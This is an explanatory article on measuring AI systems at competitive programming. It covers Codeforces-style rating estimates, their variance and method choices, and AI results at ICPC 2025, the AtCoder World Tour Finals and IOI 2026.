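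| Time and memory limits | Need calibration, often without reference timings | Need calibration, which official solutions and known slow programs make easier | Enforced on the site's current machines | Same machines and limits as the contestants |
| Contamination | High risk for old problems | Depends on the problem's date and the model's cutoff | Depends on the problem's date and the model's cutoff | Very low risk for new problems |
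| Cost | Low | Moderate, mainly expert time to set up and check the judge | Little local computing, but submission limits and a need for permission | High, with a fixed date, few problems and often heavy computing |
| Repeatability | High if the tests and software stay fixed | High if the tests, software and machine stay fixed | Limited, because tests, hardware and access can change | The event happens once; only an unchanged model can retry the problems fairly |

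## Ratings that compare models with human contestants

A solve rate of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same problems. Many developers therefore report a Codeforces rating, which puts a model on the same scale as the site's human contestants. They usually estimate the rating from simulated contests, and the result depends heavily on how they run them.

### What a rating predicts

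If contestant A has rating a and contestant B has rating b, the chance that B finishes ahead of A is:

1 / (1 + 10^((a − b)/400))

Two contestants with equal ratings have an even chance of finishing ahead of each other. A contestant rated 200 points higher than another finishes ahead about 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher does so about 91% of the time.

Adding up these chances for all of A's opponents gives the number of people expected to finish ahead of A. A's expected place is one more than that number, as Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov (2015) explains in *Open Codeforces Rating System*. For example, before one round, a contestant rated 3503 had an expected place of about 1.7.

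Suppose a model rated 1600 competes against three people rated 1200, 1600 and 2000. Their chances of beating it are 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91, which add up to 1.5. The model's expected place is one more than this sum, or 2.5.

After a round, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of each contestant's expected and actual places and finds the rating that would give that mean as the expected place. The contestant's rating then moves halfway towards that value, with a small adjustment to prevent inflation.

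### How CodeElo turns a place into a rating

For each contest in CodeElo, Quan and colleagues search for the rating at which the model's place among the human contestants would equal its expected place. Their preprint gives this equation, where m is the model's place, r is its rating and rᵢ is the rating of each human contestant:

m = sum of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)) over all human contestants

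The right-hand side is the expected number of people ahead of the model, and it omits the 1 that must be added to get the model's expected place. Codeforces' own post had the same omission until MikeMirzayanov corrected it on 1 November 2015. With n human contestants, the model can finish anywhere from first to place n + 1, but the right-hand side is a sum of n probabilities, each below 1, so it is always less than n. No rating therefore satisfies the printed equation when the model finishes in either of the last two places.

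If the model finishes second against the three people in the example, one person finished ahead of it, so the three people's chances of beating it should add up to 1. This gives a rating of 1814. The printed equation sets the sum to 2, which gives 1386.

In a contest with thousands of people, one extra person hardly matters in the middle of the standings. But omitting the 1 from the equation lowers a model's rating by at least 120 points in second place, 18 in tenth and 2 in hundredth. The omission may be only a misprint, since the researchers' code could still add the 1. *When Elo Lies*, which follows CodeElo's method, prints the same equation.

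Even a correctly calculated rating is not an official account rating. *Solvita* (2026), which presents a system for solving contest problems, also uses CodeElo's method and describes its result as an estimate based on the contests tested.

### How much a rating varies by chance

In CodeElo, most models' single-contest ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Most models solved only a few problems per contest, so solving one more could raise the rating sharply. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the standard deviation to about 50, as dividing by the square root of 54 predicts, which gives a 95% interval of about 100 points either way. The 317-point gap between o1-mini (1578) and QwQ-32B-Preview (1261) is clear, but three other models' ratings of 629, 631 and 634 are effectively equal.

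Quan and colleagues argue that their average is more stable than an official rating, which depends mostly on recent contests. They are right, but they overstate the difference. They describe an official rating as moving halfway to each new result and conclude that it varies as much as a single-contest rating. Under that rule, its variance would settle at a third of the single-contest value. If single-contest ratings had a standard deviation of 400 points, the standard deviation would be about 230 for the official rating and about 54 for the 54-contest average.

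A model's rating can also change when it repeats the same contests. *When Elo Lies* reports three runs of five models on eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832, 1503 and 1483 across the three runs, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1919 and 1948. In one contest, DeepSeek V3.1's rating differed by 1348 points between two runs because it solved one problem in the first and none in the second.

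### Choices that change the rating

A model's rating depends on the kind of contest used, and averaging over more contests of the same kind does not remove this effect. In CodeElo, o1-mini's rating was 1197 in combined Division 1 and 2 contests, 1541 in Division 2, 1906 in Division 3 and 1792 in Division 4, the easiest. Its overall rating of 1578 is close to the Division 2 figure because 33 of the 54 contests were in that division.

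A model can get a lower rating from easy contests than from hard ones. In *When Elo Lies*, Kimi K2 averaged 2388.5 in Division 1 but 1500.5 in Division 4, where MiniMax-M2 had the same average. That rating may be a ceiling, because Division 4 is for people rated up to 1400, and even beating almost all of them is weak evidence of a much higher rating. These averages are very uncertain because they cover only two contests per division.

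Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating at medium reasoning effort rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with ten. The order of submissions also matters, because failed submissions before a correct one lower the score. *When Elo Lies* compares submitting a correct program first with submitting it after all the failed ones. The largest difference in any contest was 394 points, but the difference for DeepSeek V3.1 averaged only 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

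CodeElo does not deduct points for solving time. Zheng and colleagues estimate that ignoring the time people need to write code adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating.

OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal for testing its programs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that tools explain most of the nearly 400-point gap between this and their own rating of 2334. But the two evaluations may have differed in reasoning effort, contests and rating method, so the gap does not isolate the effect of tools. The programming language also affects ratings, which were higher for C++ than for Python in CodeElo.

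A model limited to ten submissions can still write any number of programs. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI generated 1,162 programs per problem with o3 and used a learned scoring function to choose which to submit. On one problem rated 2300, six of the 1,162 were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but o3's first submission was accepted.

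The same paper measures the effect of selection on o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further for contests. Its rating was 1807 without selection, 2092 after OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full selection method.

### Three ways to calculate a rating

LiveCodeBench Pro does not rank models against people in a contest. Zheng and colleagues instead use each problem's official difficulty rating and treat the problem as an opponent that the model beats by solving it. For a model rated r and a problem rated d, the chance of success is:

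1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

The model's estimated rating is the one that best fits its successes and failures. The estimate also includes a prior, an initial assumption about likely ratings, which keeps it finite if the model solves every problem or none.

Suppose a model tries problems rated 1200, 1600 and 2000 and solves two. Without the prior, its rating is 1814. It would get the same rating for finishing second against three people with those ratings, because the calculation is the same.

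The rating is the same whichever two problems the model solved. If two models attempt the same problems, the one that solves more gets the higher rating, even if the other solves harder ones. Zheng and colleagues say that their method gives more credit for solving harder problems, but it does so only when models attempt different sets. In a Codeforces contest, by contrast, harder problems are usually worth more points.

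The method ignores solving speed, and Zheng and colleagues present this as an advantage. Time still has an indirect effect, because the difficulty ratings reflect what people could solve during a contest.

OpenAI ranks models against people, as CodeElo does, but treats time differently. For each problem it solves, a model receives the median score of the people who solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. The researchers then find the rating that makes the model's places across the contests most likely. They report that this method recovers the known ratings of human contestants.

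| | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the rating | Place among people in each contest | Difficulty of solved and unsolved problems | Place among people in each contest |
| Codeforces contests | 54, excluding Division 1 | All divisions | 12, either Division 1 or open to everyone |
| Attempts per problem | 8 | 1 in the main results | 10 |
| Solving time | Within the first minute | Ignored | Median human score |
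| Tools | None | None | o3 could run code |

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 30-billion-parameter model, uses LiveCodeBench Pro's problems and tests for 40 contests, but ranks the model against human contestants and allows eight submissions per problem. It reports results with and without a Python tool separately.

The next table compares ratings for the same models, though the exact versions may differ.

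| Model | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 668 | 592 | 808 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 710 | 617 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 1442 | 2029, later 1530 |
| o4-mini | – | 2116 | 2719 |

The developers' figures are higher in every case, but the developers often used more generous settings. *When Elo Lies* states that DeepSeek's two figures for R1 are for the same version of the model. A difference of a few hundred points between ratings from different evaluations is therefore poor evidence that one model is better.

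### The ratings that laboratories have published

DeepMind estimated AlphaCode's rating at 1238 in 2022. By September 2026, DeepSeek was reporting 3471 for one of its models.

| System | Year of report | Rating | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 2022 | 1238 | 10 contests, 10 submissions per problem |
| o1-preview | 2025 | 1258 | OpenAI's 12 contests |
| o1 | 2025 | 1673 | OpenAI's 12 contests |
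| o1-ioi | 2025 | 2214 | OpenAI's 12 contests, with its full selection method |
| o3 | 2025 | 2724 | OpenAI's 12 contests, choosing from 1,162 programs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 3206 | 14 contests, 10 submissions from 32 programs |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 3471 | DeepSeek's later report |

OpenAI's ratings are the easiest to compare with one another because the company used the same contests and scoring for all its models, although the systems had different tools and selected programs in different ways. AlphaCode and o1-preview have almost the same rating, but they faced different problems and opponents three years apart, so the similar ratings do not mean that they were equally good.

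*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an evaluation similar to OpenAI's, with 114 problems from Division 1 contests and the same scoring for time. Comparing o3's 2724 with V4-Pro's 3206 is therefore more meaningful than most comparisons between companies, although the contests were different. DeepSeek's model card lists GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052. If single-contest ratings vary as much as they did in CodeElo, an average over 14 contests has a standard error of 80 to 134 points, so the 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 is not evidence that V4-Pro is better.

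*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives V4-Pro a higher rating, 3348. DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro in April and the final version in August, so the two figures may be for different versions. The later report rates V4.1-Flash 123 points above V4-Pro, which implies that V4.1-Flash would place higher about two thirds of the time.

Percentiles also depend on which people are counted. DeepMind placed AlphaCode's rating of 1238 in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. In Quan and colleagues' table of Codeforces users from November 2024, the same rating is only at about the 61st percentile. Near the top, small differences in percentile correspond to large differences in rating. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), which uses LiveCodeBench Pro's rating method, puts 2400 in the top 1% and 2700 above about 99.9%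 of contestants.

### When few people are rated higher

In early 2025, OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants, but the best human contestants still solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered. *DeepSeek-V4* places V4-Pro 23rd among human contestants, a level at which a rating depends on results against very few people.

Suppose ten people rated 3200 enter a contest, and everyone else is too weak to affect the calculation. The table shows the rating a model would earn from each place.

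| Model's place | Rating |
|---|---|
| 6th | 3200 |
| 4th | 3347 |
| 3rd | 3441 |
| 2nd | 3582 |
| 1st | No finite value |

Moving from third to second raises the model's rating by 141 points, and a single problem could determine which place it gets. If the model comes first, or wins every contest in a longer evaluation, a higher rating always fits the result better, so the calculation has no finite answer. A published rating would then depend on the limit or prior the researchers chose.

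How time is scored also matters more at the top. Under OpenAI's scoring, a model that solves every problem receives median human scores, so a person who solves them all faster than usual can still finish ahead. Counting the model's real solving time might put it first, which would change its rating even though it had solved the same problems.

LiveCodeBench Pro's method has a similar limit because Codeforces problem ratings stop at 3500. Once a model solves nearly all the hardest problems, few failures remain from which to estimate its rating.

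Very high ratings are also hard to tell apart. A model rated 400 points above the best human should lose to that person in one contest out of 11, and a model rated 800 points above in one out of 101. Evaluations of 12 or 14 contests are far too short to distinguish these loss rates reliably. Harder problems that some models still fail would separate the models better.

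## AI systems in live contests

Since 2025, several companies have run AI systems on contest problems during the contest, before anyone has published solutions. The official judge tests the programs, and the AI systems have the same number of hours as the human contestants. But the companies decide how much computing power to use, and most have not disclosed it.

### The ICPC World Finals in 2025

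At the ICPC contest in Baku in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to attempt 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, the system received the same PDF as the students and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. GPT-5 and an unreleased reasoning model both wrote programs, and the unreleased model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct on 11 problems. The unreleased model solved the remaining problem on the ninth submission, after GPT-5 had struggled with it.

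OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2025) say that they did not train any model specifically for the contest, and that the models could compile and test programs but had no internet access.

Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports a total time of 677 minutes, which would have put it second among the teams. The system competed remotely and started ten minutes late. If its total excludes that delay, adding ten minutes for each solved problem gives 777 minutes, which is still less than the 1,116 minutes of the University of Tokyo, the fastest team with 10 problems.

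Google's system solved Problem C, which no team solved, within half an hour. The task is to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of ducts that can each be open, closed or partly open. The system gave every reservoir a priority, used dynamic programming to find the best flow for those priorities, and searched for the priorities that constrained the flow most.

On the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems, solving the last on its third attempt in minute 298 of 300. Without that solution, the team would have had 10 problems and 1,140 minutes of penalty time, and Google's system would have ranked above every human team.

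Neither company said how much computing power it used. Google ran several agents that each proposed solutions, tested them and built on one another's attempts, whereas the members of a student team share one computer. ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but as Lin and Cheng note, it did not validate the system that produced them.

There is no newer World Finals result. ICPC had scheduled the 2026 finals in Dubai for November but now gives the dates as 4 to 9 April 2027.

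### Contests where running time is a resource

AtCoder's heuristic contests, unlike pass/fail ones, reward programs for using all their allowed time. No known method finds the best answer to these problems quickly enough, so a program searches until its time is almost up and prints the best answer it has found.

Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* gives the example of choosing 50 delivery orders out of 1,000 and planning the shortest route for them, a problem with roughly 10^200 combinations.

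A common approach is simulated annealing. The program starts with any route, makes a small random change and keeps it if the route gets shorter. It sometimes keeps a change that makes the route longer, because otherwise it could get stuck on a mediocre route that no small change improves. Usually, the program accepts an increase in length of d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that it lowers as it runs. It accepts an increase of 10 about 37% of the time when T is 10, but only about one time in 22,000 when T is 1.

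Suppose a program has 2 seconds to shorten a route that loops through 100 stops. Reversing the order of some consecutive stops replaces only two legs of the route. To find the new length, the program can add up all 100 legs again, or it can subtract the two old legs and add the two new ones. If each distance takes 10 nanoseconds to calculate and everything else takes no time, the first method tests 2 million changes and the second 50 million. Both methods produce a valid route, but the second will usually produce a shorter one.

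The judging machine's speed matters more in a heuristic contest than in a pass/fail one. On a computer half as fast, merge sort still finishes well within its time limit, but a heuristic program completes only half as much of its search and may score lower. The program must also stop before the limit, because a late answer normally earns nothing on that test.

### ALE-Bench and Sakana AI's win

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, worked with AtCoder to turn 40 past heuristic problems into an offline benchmark, ALE-Bench. It includes the contests' visualisation tools, an environment for running code, and software that calculates where a program would have ranked among the human contestants.

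Ordinary models that spent four hours revising their programs performed at about the level of the median contestant. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent reached the top 6.8%. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, included advice on common techniques in its prompt, and generated many alternative programs.

With AtCoder's permission, the same agent also entered two live contests, each with more than 1,000 people. It placed 154th in the first (top 16%) and 21st in the second (top 2%). The offline figure lies between the two, which is some evidence that ALE-Bench reflects live performance, but two contests are too few to rule out an advantage from familiar problems. The agent did better in four-hour contests than in two-week ones. Sakana AI estimates that in four hours a person might revise a program a dozen times and a model about 100 times. The agent also repeatedly exceeded time limits because it misjudged how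 long its code would take to run.

A later version won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 on 14 December 2025, ahead of 804 people. Contestants had to plan 500 steps of production using machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. The problem's author expected them to draft an overall plan and then refine its details by simulated annealing.

ALE-Agent's program used those two stages but differed in the details. While drafting, it valued machines that were not yet running as if they were. While refining, it sometimes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, which helped it abandon a poor overall strategy. It also used precomputed tables and a fast simulation to fit more attempts into the available time. The agent made its first submission two hours into the four-hour contest and immediately took first place. It briefly fell behind, then led from about the two-and-a-half-hour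 mark to the end.

Sakana AI disclosed unusually detailed figures on the resources behind the win. The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, at a total cost of about $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, thought that people were still better at the drafting stage, and attributed the win to an enormous number of trials combined with the models' reasoning. The win was the agent's best result. Its rating across all its heuristic contests would have placed it 66th among active users.

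### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

AtCoder's World Tour Finals bring together about a dozen of the best contestants in each division. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* shows that OpenAI sponsored the 2025 heuristic final. OpenAI also entered its own model. Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho), a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee, won the ten-hour contest with about 1.81 trillion points, and the model came second with 1.65 trillion. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model ran without human help, and OpenAI did not reveal which model it was.

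heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that the model was comparable to o3 and that all participants worked on identical hardware supplied by AtCoder. That can only be true of the machines that ran the contestants' programs. A model like o3 runs in a data centre, and nobody has published how much of one OpenAI used.

In July 2026 OpenAI won both AtCoder finals. The heuristic final lasted two days, and the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the winning score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. A system that kept working through the night would have gained hours that people needed for sleep.

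The algorithm final gave contestants seven hours for five problems:

| Problem | Points | Solved by OpenAI's system | Solved by any of the 12 human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1,500 | Yes | No |
| D | 2,500 | Yes, after about three hours | Yes |
| E | 2,500 | Yes, last of the five | No |

The system scored all 8,300 points. The best human contestant scored 4,300, which is possible only with A, B and D.

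The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system solved problems A, B and C at its usual speed, even though C was hard for people. It failed several times on D and E. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said the system had typically solved every problem in earlier contests within an hour. He considered D and E much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. He also said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems in this final.

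Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small amount of extra software to increase the computing used per problem. The system had no internet access. OpenAI, which again sponsored the event, did not say how much computing the system used or how many programs it generated. Under AtCoder's rules, a wrong submission adds a five-minute penalty that matters only in a tie on points, so the failed attempts on D and E did not affect the result.

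### The International Olympiad in Informatics in 2026

OpenAI's results at the IOI improved from the 49th percentile in 2024 to sixth place against 330 human contestants in 2025, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 out of 600 points on that year's problems. The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). A gold medal required 361.12 points.

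NVIDIA's run was unofficial and unsupervised, but kept to the contestants' limits. For each problem, Ficek and colleagues had the system work in five rounds:

1. The model writes 200 programs.
2. The software groups similar programs and submits ten that differ from one another.
3. The judge returns each program's score on every subtask.
4. The model receives the best programs and scores so far, and uses them to write the next 200.

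For each problem, the model wrote 800 programs over the first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth. In the fifth round it also wrote test generators and a scoring script, which the system used to pick the last ten submissions. In total, the system submitted 50 of the 1,800 programs.

The IOI's rules suit this method because rejected submissions carry no penalty and subtask scores show which part of a problem remains unsolved. Human contestants may also submit 50 programs per problem, but would struggle to write that many different ones in five hours. On the 2025 IOI problems, a more general version of the method averaged 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge only accepts or rejects each program, its average rose from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6.

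Because the contest had a fixed duration, NVIDIA chose a faster version of its model that could make more, slightly worse attempts. Storing the model's numbers less precisely, together with other changes, made it generate text 3.7 times as fast, but its average score with one program per problem fell from 59.4% to 52.8% on the 2025 IOI problems.

### How strong the evidence is

The table compares what the companies have disclosed.

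| Entry | Computing or number of attempts | Internet access | Availability of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | Undisclosed | None | GPT-5 public, second model unreleased |
| Google, ICPC 2025 | Several agents, total undisclosed | Not stated | Only a lighter version public |
| OpenAI, AtCoder heuristic 2025 | Undisclosed | Not stated | Unreleased |
| Sakana AI, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | 4,773 model calls, about $1,300 in total | Not stated | Both models available commercially |
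| OpenAI, AtCoder algorithm 2026 | Undisclosed | None | Comparable to a model about to be released |
| NVIDIA, IOI 2026 | 1,800 programs per problem, up to 760 GPUs | None | Release planned |

The results are still meaningful when computing power is unequal. A correct program for AtCoder's Problem E is correct regardless of how many failed drafts came before it, and no finalist found one. But the results show what a company can achieve with a large budget, rather than what a user would get from one request to the same model. Ficek and colleagues likewise describe their own result as a comparison of systems under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources.

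The level of the best human contestant also varies by event. IOI contestants are school pupils and ICPC contestants are university students, while the AtCoder finals are for the strongest competitors in the world. OpenAI's two AtCoder wins are therefore better evidence than NVIDIA's higher score at the IOI that AI systems outperform people.

A live contest has so few problems that it gives only a rough estimate of a system's solve rate. A system with a 55% chance of solving each problem would solve five out of five about one time in 20, and a system with a 78% chance would solve 12 out of 12 about as often. The AtCoder result is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the best human contestants in the world collectively solved only three of the same five problems.

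Most of these systems also had only one run at the contest, but NVIDIA afterwards ran its standard method on the IOI problems five times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 points, with an average of 521.72. At least one run therefore fell below the top human score, and a less lucky live run could have done the same. The repeats show how much chance affects the model's answers, but not how the score would change with six different problems.

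Companies may also publicise successes and stay silent about failures. AtCoder announced its 2026 matches in advance, so a defeat would have been public, as it was in 2025. If NVIDIA's unofficial run had gone badly, outsiders might never have heard of it.

Even with these objections, prior access to the solutions is an unlikely explanation, because the problems were new and several of the systems had no internet access. Memorisation may explain part of a high score on an old dataset, but it cannot explain a correct solution to a new problem that no finalist solved.

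### What contest problems can still measure

Understanding AI concludes that July 2026 was probably the last time people had a realistic chance against the top AI systems in a programming competition. If so, another first-place finish will be of little use in determining which of those systems is best. Problem setters could write harder problems, as AtCoder did, but a human contest still needs problems that some people can solve. If no human solves a problem, the human results can't be used to measure how hard it is.

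Contest problems can still distinguish models that have one attempt and no feedback. Ficek and colleagues tested several open models this way, averaging over many runs. The IOI column shows the share of points, and the others show the share of problems solved.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.8% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
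| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40.8% | 32.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.7% | 45.8% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is large on all three sets, and even the best model is far from full marks on the two contests. Small gaps mean less, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 3.9-point lead over GLM-5.2 at the ICPC, which is less than half a problem out of 12. The contests were already public when the researchers ran the test. NVIDIA kept the problems out of its own additional training data but could not do so for other companies' models.

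Cost is another useful measure. On the 2025 IOI problems, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash earned 55.3%. GLM-5.2 also wrote shorter answers, averaging about 86,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) compared with 120,000. It therefore used roughly 1,300 tokens per percentage point, while DeepSeek used 2,200. Because prices per token differ, a proper comparison would use the money spent on all attempts, including failed ones.

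An evaluator could compare systems that solve every problem by reducing their compute until they begin to fail. NVIDIA's live run used at most 7,600 GPU-hours (a peak of 760 GPUs over a ten-hour contest). A system that achieved the same score with a tenth of that compute would be a clear advance, but the improvement would not appear in the score. Evaluators could also compare how long systems take to reach a solution. OpenAI's system needed less than an hour for most earlier AtCoder contests but about three hours for Problem D.

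The remaining option is to use problems without a maximum score. ALE-Bench uses AtCoder's heuristic problems, on which a program that already beats every human entry can still improve. Its rank against people is no longer informative at that point, so evaluators need to compare raw scores. These are harder to interpret because a 5% shorter route may be a trivial gain on one problem and a major one on another. Evaluators could instead use the number of extra days people would need, which Dębiak estimated, but measuring it would require experts to keep working after the contest.

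Frontier-CS, a benchmark of open-ended computer science problems, applies graded scoring to a wider range of tasks. In one, the program must place n points inside a ball of radius 1 so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. It has 2 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 20 tests. In another, it must rearrange a list into the smallest possible order in as few operations as possible. A checker can verify these answers and measure their quality even if nobody knows the best one.

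Offline datasets with open-ended scoring still have the older difficulties. Frontier-CS includes past AtCoder heuristic problems, whose solutions are public. Some of its problem statements also give time and memory limits that differ from the judge's settings. For a problem about filling a grid with digits, the statement gives limits of 1 minute and 814 MB, but the judge allows 1 second and 128 MB. For a poker problem, the statement gives a limit of 10 seconds, but the judge allows 100 seconds.

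Such a mismatch can seriously distort a score when running time is a resource. A program set to search for 50 seconds on the grid problem would run out of time before printing anything, and one set to stop after 9 seconds on the poker problem would leave more than 90% of its time unused.
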